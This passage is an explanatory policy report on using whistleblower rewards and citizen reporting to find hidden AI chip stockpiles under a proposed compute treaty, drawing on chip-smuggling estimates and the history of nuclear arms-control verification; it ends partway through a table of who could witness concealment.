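# Whistleblower rewards and societal verification against hidden AI chip stockpiles

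## What a hidden AI chip stockpile is and why people may reveal it

A hidden AI chip stockpile is a set of AI chips that the owner is required to declare but has not. The chips may be running in an unlisted data centre or stored in a warehouse. Whistleblower rewards and societal verification are two ways of finding such a stockpile through people who know about it. A whistleblower is an insider, such as an employee, contractor, supplier or official, who reports a violation they learned of through work. The reward is usually a share of the money that authorities collect from the violator. Societal verification means checking compliance with a treaty through the public, mainly by asking citizens to report suspected violations to an authority. Nobody has yet run either kind of programme against a hidden chip stockpile, so much of the case for them rests on analogy with other fields.

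### AI chips and limits on training

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units, which Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market, first designed for 3D video games (The Korea Times, *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, 2026). Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters, and developers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations.

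Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the usual conversion, which divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. The case figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply that one Nvidia B200, a newer chip, equals about two and a half H100s.

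Proposals to cap AI training usually start from the chips, because governments can count them more easily than algorithms and data, which travel as files. AI chips are expensive physical objects from a narrow supply chain, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability, published a draft treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 operations. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist.

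Under the draft, any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared facility that foreign inspectors can enter. Each state has 120 days from entry into force to find these sets, move them and hand over a register with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Chips in one place count together even if they are not connected, so an undeclared warehouse of boxed chips above the limit is a violation, just as a secret data centre is. Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

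Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic runs at half its peak speed, or about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the 10^24-operation limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 1.2 days, while 16 would need two years. The 1.2-day figure assumes that the chips are already installed, linked and working efficiently together, so a boxed stockpile would take longer because the chips must first be unpacked and connected.

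Scher and colleagues argue that the danger of a hidden stockpile depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total, so a few thousand could matter even when factories are making many more. Better algorithms also make a given stock more useful over time. By the estimate they cite, the operations needed to reach a fixed level of ability have fallen roughly threefold a year. At that pace, a stock too small to worry about today could do in three years what would now take 27 times as many chips.

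### Running chips and boxed chips

A large data centre is hard to hide while it runs. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 draw 7 megawatts before cooling. Sites of that size have substations and heat signatures that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They consider the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A state could try to disguise a large site as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so they suggest that inspectors visit smelters.

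Chips in storage draw no power and give off no heat, and from above the building that holds them looks like any other warehouse. They also take up little space. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's own version of this server is roughly 36 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep, and weighs about 130 kg. With two boxed servers on each standard 1.2 by 1 metre pallet, the stockpile takes 625 pallets. These cover 750 square metres in a single layer without aisles, less than two basketball courts, and would fill about thirty long lorries. The servers alone weigh some 160 tonnes. The same computing capacity in B200s would need only about 4,000 chips, or 250 pallets.

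The newest equipment is bulkier per unit. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, a later Nvidia generation, stands two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The same article describes one in a Shanghai data centre, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once argued that such racks were too big to smuggle. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that, according to prosecutors, smugglers in Taiwan moved 74 large servers with forklifts and shipping containers.

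Storing chips unused also costs the owner money. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million, and chips lose value as faster ones appear. A firm that wants to make money has little reason to keep them in storage, but a state that fears a future treaty, or plans to break one, might accept the loss.

### How chips drop out of sight

The best evidence on concealment comes from smuggling in breach of US export controls, which since 2022 have barred sales of advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Smugglers often use diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country takes lawful delivery and sends the chips on. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Chinese sellers who told reporters that they used overseas shell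 companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege $510 million worth went on to China, and that the defendants used substitute servers and swapped identification labels to deceive auditors. In a Taiwanese case, prosecutors say the suspects forged documents and listed Japan as the destination. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* describes both cases, which were still before the courts in November 2026.

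False declarations would matter more if owners had to register their chips than they do now. An owner could list 8,000 chips and keep 10,000, or report working chips as scrapped. A similar gap has already been reported. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the gap of about 50,000 as an allegation of diversion, because an inventory shortfall does not show where the chips went.

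Renting chips remotely may defeat the purpose of an export control without creating a hidden stockpile. For example, a customer in Shenzhen can log in to chips in Malaysia whose owner has publicly disclosed their location.

### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published figures come from models. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes for 2024, small purchases through shell companies and large ones through front companies posing as cloud providers. Its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Separately, its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers warned that the sellers' numbers were probably unreliable.

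The fullest estimate so far is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median corresponds to some 466,000 physical chips and to about a third of China's computing capacity. Epoch AI reached it from two directions:

- On the diversion side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for allegations that may prove false, then scaled them up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of 530,000.
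- On the resale side, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might handle, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave 700,000.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Its central guess is a quarter, by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The published estimates are also less independent than they seem. The resale side of Epoch AI's model borrows from CNAS, and a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents starts from the CNAS figure for 2024.

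Other estimates go both higher and lower. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably already moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware converted this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Either count, in H100-equivalents, would be well above Epoch AI's upper bound, though the SemiAnalysis figure covers a later period. The conversion assumes that the gigawatts measure only the chips. If they include the rest of the server and the cooling, the count would be lower. SemiAnalysis has not published its own chip count.

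At the other end, C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used procurement records to document at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. This is a minimum count for only one kind of buyer. In a statement to Tom's Hardware for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia called diversion "a drop in the bucket" and put it at under half of one percent in recent court cases. Court cases cover only detected smuggling, and half a percent of ten million chips would still be 50,000.

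The CNAS and Epoch AI models count chips that entered China, whether or not they are in use. Most are probably running, since grey-market buyers can pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The estimates show how many chips can get past export controls and so could end up in a future stockpile.

### What the law requires now

As of late 2026, no country appears to impose a general duty to declare AI chips, and no treaty does. The newest US rule, issued in November 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, requires licences for some chip sales. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing capacity than about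 750 H100s provide. Exporters must also keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, so an employee might one day report a new customer even though no chips have moved.

Malaysia may come closer to requiring a declaration. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Until such duties exist, an owner who only keeps quiet about lawfully bought chips breaks no rule that an informant could report. Reward schemes for chip reports therefore target export violations. One example is the scheme in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US Senate bill from April 2025.

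### Hiding from a government and hiding by one

When a firm hides chips from its own government, the authorities can use legal powers to investigate. They can demand sales records from manufacturers and distributors, question the technicians who build data centres, search premises and pose as buyers. An employee can also report the firm, and a court can protect that employee.

When the government is hiding the chips, it uses the same powers to conceal them. Other states must rely on satellites, spies, samples of sales records and whatever inspections the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified programme will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is less likely for a country with its own chip industry or a large black market, and China has both. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as more useful when the government is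 hiding the chips than when it is not, because insiders know things that foreign inspectors cannot otherwise learn. But these insiders also run a greater risk, since their own country may treat a report to a foreign power as espionage.

Smuggling into China already shows that people's willingness to report hidden chips depends heavily on whose law is being broken. Chinese law does not forbid the resale of restricted Nvidia chips, and universities have bought them on the public record. A warehouse worker in Shanghai who sees a pallet of B200s has seen a breach of American law but not of Chinese law, so the worker has no local authority to tell and may not think anything is wrong.

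Discoveries so far have come more from paperwork and accident than from informants. Taiwanese investigators found the 74 servers during a drug-smuggling case. Bloomberg identified the Shanghai rack by looking up a serial number from loan documents in a public warranty database. An Israeli security firm spotted 32 restricted chips in China Telecom's network through monitoring software that outsiders can often access. Network traces like these come from chips in use, so chips still in boxes leave fewer traces.

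People have to buy, ship, store and account for hidden chips, and one of them might speak out, partly from conviction. Scher and colleagues argue that states would sign a treaty like theirs only amid widespread fear of AI, and that the same fear would produce whistleblowers, especially if leaders presented reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. The argument is weaker where a government picks its staff for loyalty and tells them that the other side is cheating too. Money is the other motive, and a reward would have to compete with what concealment pays. CNAS, which wants Congress to reward reports of export violations, calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the BIS enforcement budget is $55 million a year.

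## Citizen reporting in arms control: the proposals and the record

Scientists and arms-control scholars proposed citizen reporting for nuclear weapons long before anyone suggested limiting AI chips. A state could sign a treaty, declare most of its weapons and hide the rest, and foreign inspectors would not know where to look. A chip register would face the same problem. The idea of citizen reporting goes back to 1946, when the physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote an essay on whether inspection could avert an arms race. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a Princeton University workshop report, traces the history from there. Most of the detailed proposals date from 1956 to 1961.

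### Why inspectors might need the public

The fullest early study was *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a collection of papers. Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, examined whether inspectors could check a ban on producing major weapons. He found that they could watch current production fairly well but would have much more trouble with weapons a state had already made.

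Melman considered two ways to check a declared inventory. The first was to read the records, since armies keep detailed accounts of costly equipment and give it serial numbers, but a government could forge the papers or keep two sets of books. The second was to estimate a factory's past output from its inputs. Two of his contributors tried this at a plant in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. They measured how output varied with inputs over a trial period, so that inspectors could estimate past production from old records of, for example, water or electricity use. The likely error was too large for checking a weapons declaration, and the method would probably have missed managers steadily removing a fixed share of the products for years. Melman concluded that the problem of verifying past production from materials accounts was "substantially unsolved".

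Melman also asked three teams of civilians to plan ways around his inspection system. They found that producing complex weapons in secret would be very difficult. One team thought the best time for a state to hide weapons would be while the treaty was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. An owner of AI chips could likewise hide them in the months before a register opened.

Melman proposed "inspection by the people" as a way to detect secret weapons production. He estimated that building 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour across almost every skilled trade. With so many people involved, one defector could reveal the project. Bansak (2012), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes Melman's claim that "only one leak" would be enough to frustrate the use of a secret stockpile.

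The labour estimate covers only production. Melman wrote that secret inventories would also need many people, but he gave no figure, and one of his evasion teams described a weapons system that as few as six men could operate. AI chips are closer to this harder case. Manufacturers make them openly and lawfully, so only the people who divert, move and store them need to keep a secret.

Melman proposed that the treaty make reporting a legal duty for citizens. Inspectors would receive broadcasting time and newspaper space to explain which machines, processes and accidents pointed to a violation. People would send reports to a published address in the capital. To check that the government was not intercepting letters, inspectors would constantly post test mail from different parts of the country and treat a missing or opened letter as a warning. They would also protect informants, if necessary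 by helping them to leave the country.

### Duties, rewards and protection

Lewis Bohn had raised the idea in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with close ties to the military, and developed it in a 1961 essay. He wrote of "non-physical inspection", in which inspectors would try to find out what people knew instead of looking for buildings, materials or tremors in the ground, as ordinary inspectors do.

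*Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) quotes Bohn's proposal that every government in an arms-control agreement make it a crime to break the agreement or to conceal a known violation from the international agency. Each government would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation. Inspectors could therefore test a government's good faith before anyone had reported a violation, by checking whether its newspapers carried the notices.

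The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn turned the idea into treaty language in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a revised United Nations Charter. Under their clause, any person with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules on rewards for informants and on asylum for them and their families. No nation could penalise an informant, directly or indirectly.

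A government that was itself cheating could ignore the clause's ban on penalties and leave the duty to report unenforced. Other states could still pay a reward and grant asylum, but only to someone who managed to get a message out and then leave the country. The MIRI draft treaty on AI also includes asylum.

Szilard proposed a tax-free reward of one million dollars, about $11 million in today's money. In one of the two payment methods he described, which Rotblat attributes to *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), the accused government would pay and could reclaim the money if the information later proved false. Informants would not have to wait for a long investigation to end. But a government hiding weapons would have to finance its own exposure, and it could refuse. Recovering the money from a false informant who had moved abroad would also be hard.

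The other version appears in *On Disarmament* (Szilard, 1961), a paper for a meeting of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. The president of the United States would use his own contingency fund to reward a report of a major violation. He would say on television and radio that the country wanted the treaty to last, that any hidden bombs must be the work of over-zealous subordinate agencies, and that citizens therefore had a patriotic duty to find and report them. The informant could take the money abroad and live there in luxury.

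The speech matters as much as the money, because it would let an informant feel loyal to the government while exposing part of it. Szilard thought this might not work in the Soviet Union, where citizens would find it hard to believe that any agency could act against the government's orders. After discussing citizen reporting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1960, he was convinced that the Soviet government would consider it seriously, but unsure whether it could create conditions in which people would dare to report. He also expected American vigilance to fade if people kept looking for bombs and never found any.

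### What people told pollsters in 1958

For Melman's study, the Columbia sociologist William Evan commissioned a poll in six countries in March 1958. The American Institute of Public Opinion, George Gallup's firm, ran it with partner organisations abroad. Interviewers asked whether people would favour a worldwide organisation that used regular inspections to make sure no nation made nuclear bombs and missiles. They then asked whether it should be each person's duty to report secret attempts to make such weapons, and whether the respondents would themselves report someone in their country who was secretly making forbidden weapons.

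| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

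Evan had expected support to fall with each question, since each demanded more of the respondent, but in the United States it rose. The comments people volunteered suggest why. Many who opposed inspection said the Russians could not be trusted, while those willing to report often said a citizen should obey the law. Their willingness to report therefore showed respect for a hypothetical law more than support for disarmament.

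Scientists and engineers matter most because they are the most likely to recognise a secret weapons project. In the sample, 84% of them said they would report a violation, against 69% of everyone else. Rotblat took this as a reason to treat them as the key group. But the evidence for the gap is thin, because only 51 of the 3,629 people interviewed were scientists or engineers, which gives the 84% a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The figures also pool all six countries. If most of the 51 were American, the right comparison would be the 80% of all Americans who said yes, and the gap would nearly disappear.

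The samples outside the United States and Britain had other weaknesses. The Indian sample covered five areas of the country and included only 61 women. In the Japanese sample, 43% of respondents were college graduates, and more than half of the manual workers were fishermen, who had particular reason to fear radioactive fallout from nuclear tests.

To check what the questions measured, Evan put them to two groups in New York. Of 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, 84% said they would report a violation. So did 59% of 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation known for its patriotism. He concluded that the questions separated people by outlook, but that some respondents were probably thinking of peace or legal duty in general.

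In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report. This gives some support to the argument by Scher and colleagues that widespread fear of AI would produce whistleblowers. But the correlation is only with what respondents said they would do, and they risked nothing by giving either answer.

A real informant would face a different choice from the one in the question, which asked about "someone" making forbidden weapons. That could mean a criminal gang or a foreign agent, and the question did not mention an employer, the respondent's own government, or the risk of losing a job or going to prison. Evan warned that opinions on such a new and hypothetical matter were probably weak guides to conduct, though he also noted that people tend to support a law more once it has passed. Melman thought inspectors would have massive support even if only half of those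 who said yes kept their word. That is true of a whole population, but the people in a secret programme are not a random sample of it, because their employers can choose them for loyalty.

### Rotblat's revival of the idea

Interest in citizen reporting faded in the 1960s. The Princeton workshop report attributes this to American fears of spying and the growth of remote monitoring, which governments kept to themselves. Bansak also points to the arrival of reconnaissance satellites. The treaties that followed relied on these national technical means. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they were the only form of verification for the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on missiles and missile defence. On-site inspection came with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range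 missiles.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and co-founded Pugwash, revived the idea after the Cold War and called it societal verification. He thought that inspectors could already check deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, but not a complete ban. For other weapons, he wrote, states generally accept verification that is 90 to 95% effective. A few hidden nuclear bombs could let a state blackmail the rest of the world, so a ban would need near-certain verification.

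Rotblat asked for a treaty clause that would make reporting a right and a duty, and would require each state to write it into national law, so that informing an international body about a state's secrets would no longer be treason. In his view, every treaty involves some loss of sovereignty, and he compared this one to Britain's acceptance that European law took precedence over its own. He also expected many people to find reporting distasteful, and hoped that education could build a "loyalty to mankind" alongside loyalty to the nation.

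As well as reports from the public, he wanted scientists and engineers to form watchdog organisations. These would keep registers of specialists and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for universities that recruited more young scientists than their projects needed, and for large purchases of unusual equipment. This could work for weapons that need nuclear physicists, but it would do little to reveal a warehouse of AI chips, which ordinary warehouse workers could run.

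Rotblat gave two reasons to expect more reports about nuclear weapons than about other weapons. Making or hiding nuclear weapons takes many specialists and complex facilities, and the public associates them with the end of civilisation. Neither reason clearly applies to a stockpile of AI chips, because few specialists would need to know about it and the chips also have ordinary commercial uses.

He was more cautious than his predecessors about the details of a reporting scheme. He thought that financial rewards beyond expenses might sometimes help but could also encourage false reports, and that people should report out of moral obligation. He also worried that a government planning to cheat could flood the system with bogus reports to discredit it, and that a false alarm could cause an international crisis. He proposed disregarding anonymous reports, investigating each informant's good faith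 before acting, and possibly punishing deliberate lies.

These filters can also discourage or exclude good information, a drawback Rotblat did not consider. The people with the best information about a state programme have the most to fear from giving their names, so an authority that ignores every anonymous report will lose some of the most useful ones. If it punishes false reports, honest people who are unsure of what they saw may keep quiet.

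He acknowledged the general view that citizen reporting would probably fail in dictatorships but argued that it was too pessimistic, using Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example. If Iraq refused to join a ban that nearly all other states had accepted, they would treat the refusal as a sign of intent and impose sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to admit international monitoring offices, which would make it easier for Iraqis to report. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The argument depends on nearly every other state being willing to isolate the one that refuses. Melman had been less hopeful about the Soviet Union. He thought inspectors there would have to work almost entirely without the public's help, although repeated invitations to cooperate might slowly change the atmosphere.

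Critics from developing countries raised a different objection in *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* (Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim), a debate published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, from India, wrote that many people in developing countries see arms control as an instrument of Western domination and may not want to help, and that those who do help may be called unpatriotic even if they break no law. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, from Malaysia, doubted that the legal duty Rotblat proposed could overcome this cynicism on its own. He thought engineers in exporting firms might cooperate for a more practical reason, because Malaysia's 2010 export-control law carried heavy penalties for people in their industry.

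Rotblat's proposal came closest to adoption in 2017, during the negotiation of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Three Princeton researchers, Zia Mian, Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser, argued for a "Rotblat clause" that would set out how citizens could report violations and how states would protect those who did. The negotiating states did not agree to it, even though they wanted a complete ban and no nuclear-armed state took part.

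### The American reward for hidden nuclear material

The United States did adopt a reward, though only for nuclear material hidden from its own authorities. The *Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955* offered up to $500,000 (about $6 million in today's money) for original information about atomic weapons or special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium. The information had to either help the government find material that someone had illegally imported, made or acquired, or concern an attempt to do so.

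Congress widened the law in 1974 and renamed it the *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act*. Informants could now also earn a reward for reporting a conspiracy. The maximum reward stayed at $500,000, and inflation has since removed most of its value.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Procedures*, the attorney general sends each claim to a committee of senior officials from three of the department's divisions, reviews its finding and decides whether to pay and how much. Any reward above $50,000 needs the president's approval. If the informant is a foreigner, the attorney general, the secretary of state and the head of the CIA decide together whether he or she may enter the United States. Entry could give the informant refuge, but he or she could not count on it before speaking.

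There appears to be no public record of any payment under the Act, but this does not show that rewards fail. Perhaps nobody has hidden a bomb in the United States, or perhaps the government paid in secret. The Act is also weak evidence about rewards for exposing a state, since it pays people to help the American government against someone else.

### Hidden arms in Palestine and Germany

Melman's collection describes a secret arms programme that the Haganah, the underground Jewish army, ran for about twenty years in Palestine under British rule. Its network of workshops, some with a handful of workers and others with more than a hundred, made small arms, grenades and mortars. The Haganah also smuggled in heavier weapons. The British knew or suspected that the network existed. They searched roads, ports and airports, and searched houses under curfew, but found no more than 1% of the arms. One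 workshop operated inside a leather tannery whose smell kept inspectors away.

Hardly anyone seems to have informed. Former operators told Melman that their leaders knew of no proven case of a British agent inside the organisation. Most of the Jewish population supported the Haganah and regarded the British as foreign rulers, so an informant would have had to betray neighbours to an outside power. The 1% figure calls for some caution because the account comes from the people who hid the arms and there is no British count to check it against.

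Germans were divided when their country broke the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its forces after the First World War. Some opposed secret rearmament, but many thought helping the Allied inspectors was treachery. The army hid weapons in hollow walls and underground, and kept others packaged and constantly moving through the railway freight system. Someone could keep 10,000 H100s moving in the same way with about thirty lorries.

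Some Germans did disclose the rearmament. In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser about the army's secret work on aircraft. In 1931 a court sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets, and rearmament continued. Melman's claim that a single leak would frustrate a secret programme assumes that somebody with the power to act will follow it up. He made such follow-up a condition of every inspection method, but the Allied inspectors had left Germany by 1929.

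### Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's bomb

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. Before he left, he secretly took about 60 photographs inside, including some of the underground plant that separated plutonium. In 1986 he gave his account to *The Sunday Times* in London. He said he opposed nuclear weapons and thought Israelis had a right to know about them.

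Foreign governments already believed that Israel had the bomb. The CIA had concluded this by 1974, and its assessment became public a few years later. Vanunu provided more detail, and nuclear scientists who examined his evidence for the newspaper estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought.

Before the article appeared on 5 October 1986, an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had persuaded Vanunu to travel from London to Rome. There Israeli agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and later jailed him again for violating its restrictions.

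His disclosure told the world more about Israel's nuclear weapons but had little effect on Israel, which kept the weapons and its policy of neither confirming nor denying them. Israel had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no inspectorate had the authority to act on his evidence. His case is better evidence of the risks of speaking out than of how a treaty with citizen reporting would work, since such a treaty would have given him a legal right to speak and somebody to tell. Rotblat named him among those whom states had punished for putting humanity above national law.

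### Hussein Kamel and Iraq's weapons

Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, had run Iraq's weapons industry and helped hide its programmes from UN inspectors. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both daughters of Saddam. A power struggle within the ruling family seems to have driven him out, and he hoped to help replace the regime.

The inspectors had already uncovered much of what Iraq was hiding. They had worked out from its imports of material for growing bacteria that it must have made biological weapons agents, and Iraq had admitted this a month before Kamel left. It still denied putting the agents into weapons.

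Within days of Kamel's flight, the government admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel. Officials then led inspectors to a chicken farm that had belonged to him, where they found more than half a million pages of documents. The government blamed him for hiding them. Much of this came out before the UN inspectors interviewed him on 22 August. The regime apparently disclosed what it feared he would reveal, and its disclosures produced more evidence than his own account did.

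Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. American officials later cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq had hidden, but said little about his claim that the weapons had been destroyed. In the run-up to the 2003 invasion they gave more weight to an Iraqi defector known as "Curveball", who had made up his story. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles, which was consistent with Kamel's account. Witnesses may therefore help show that a stockpile no longer exists, if the people they tell are willing to believe them.

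He died before this happened. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and returned to Baghdad, where gunmen from his own clan killed him and his brother within days.

### The disclosure of Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It also named companies it said were fronts for the work. The group wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, and its main member organisation was then on the US list of terrorist groups.

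Nobody outside the group knows for certain who supplied the information. The council credited its network inside Iran, while some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence passed it on. American intelligence agencies were reportedly watching the sites before the press conference. The group also got an important point wrong by describing Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Outside analysts worked out, with the help of satellite images, that it was a uranium enrichment plant.

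The disclosure nevertheless had larger effects than Vanunu's. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civil nuclear programmes, visited Natanz in February 2003. They saw a pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and halls intended to hold some 50,000. Under the version of the rules that Iran applied, it had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation. Later inspections did find violations, including Iran's failure to report uranium it had imported in 1991. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in late 2003 and resumed it in 2006.

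The IAEA could act on the disclosure because Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to answer its questions. The press conference gave the agency and governments a public reason to demand answers, even if some of them already had private information. It is not known what happened to any source inside Iran. It is also unclear whether a reward would have brought the report earlier, since the exiles had political reasons to publish.

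### Programmes that nobody reported

The known cases cannot show how often people report hidden programmes, because programmes that nobody reported or found are missing from the record. Three exposed programmes could be three out of four or three out of thirty. Epoch AI's guess at the detected share of chip smuggling has the same weakness. The public record also understates successful reporting to some extent, because intelligence services rarely publish what their informants tell them. The Palestine workshops are in that record only because the people who ran them won their state and could talk about them safely.

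To measure the missing share, Szilard suggested in his paper for Pugwash that the American government hide some bombs and rockets and invite its citizens to find them. Small committees of three to seven people would each hide one weapon. They could lie, cheat and threaten to keep the location secret, and each member would earn a bonus of a year's salary for every year the weapon stayed hidden. Anyone who reported the location to the international control commission would receive a substantial reward.

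The committee would write down how and where it had hidden each weapon. The government would deposit each account with the commission in a sealed, numbered envelope, mixed with envelopes of blank paper. When a citizen found a weapon, the government would have to point to the matching envelope. A weapon without one would be a violation. Other states could also open a random sample of, say, fifty envelopes from time to time and see how many described weapons that were still hidden. From this they could estimate how long a weapon usually stayed secret.

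Suppose the government hid 50 weapons for the game and citizens found all of them within two years. A standard statistical rule would then put the chance of a similar weapon staying hidden that long below about 6%, with 95% confidence. If citizens had missed ten, the estimated chance would be 20%. The game would also keep the public interested, since there would always be something to find. It might protect informants too, because anyone who reported a real violation could claim they thought it was part of the game.

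Szilard assumed that a government could hide its real weapons no better than those in the game, but it could probably hide the real ones better. It could choose its most loyal people and threaten them with prison or death, while the committee in the game would lose only its bonuses if someone informed. The game would then make hidden weapons look easier to find than they are. The test would be fairer if a regulator hid chips to learn how quickly people report private firms, because the regulator would have no stockpile of its own to protect. Boxes of AI chips would also be much safer to leave in a warehouse than bombs.

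## How many people would know, and the chance that one reports

Hiding AI chips takes people at every stage, from the broker who finds a seller to the engineer who runs the first program. Most would see only their own stage and have no reason to suspect wrongdoing. A reporting scheme therefore depends on how many people understand what they have seen and how likely each is to tell somebody who can act.

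### What each person could see

Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people who set up and run a data centre, and they also want authorities to watch the repair trade and smuggling networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by RAND researchers, adds construction and maintenance crews and suppliers' staff. The table below follows the chips from purchase to use. Its last column is inferred from what each job involves, since nobody appears to have studied what these workers notice.

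| Person | What they could see | Would they know it was illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Buyer, chip model, quantity, price, delivery address | Often, if the papers are false, but the broker profits from the deal |
| Customs agent | Stated contents, weight, value and recipient | Only if the goods do not match the papers |
| Driver | Both addresses and the number of pallets | Rarely |
| Warehouse worker | Labels, serial numbers, how long the boxes stay | Rarely, unless the worker has heard of the register |
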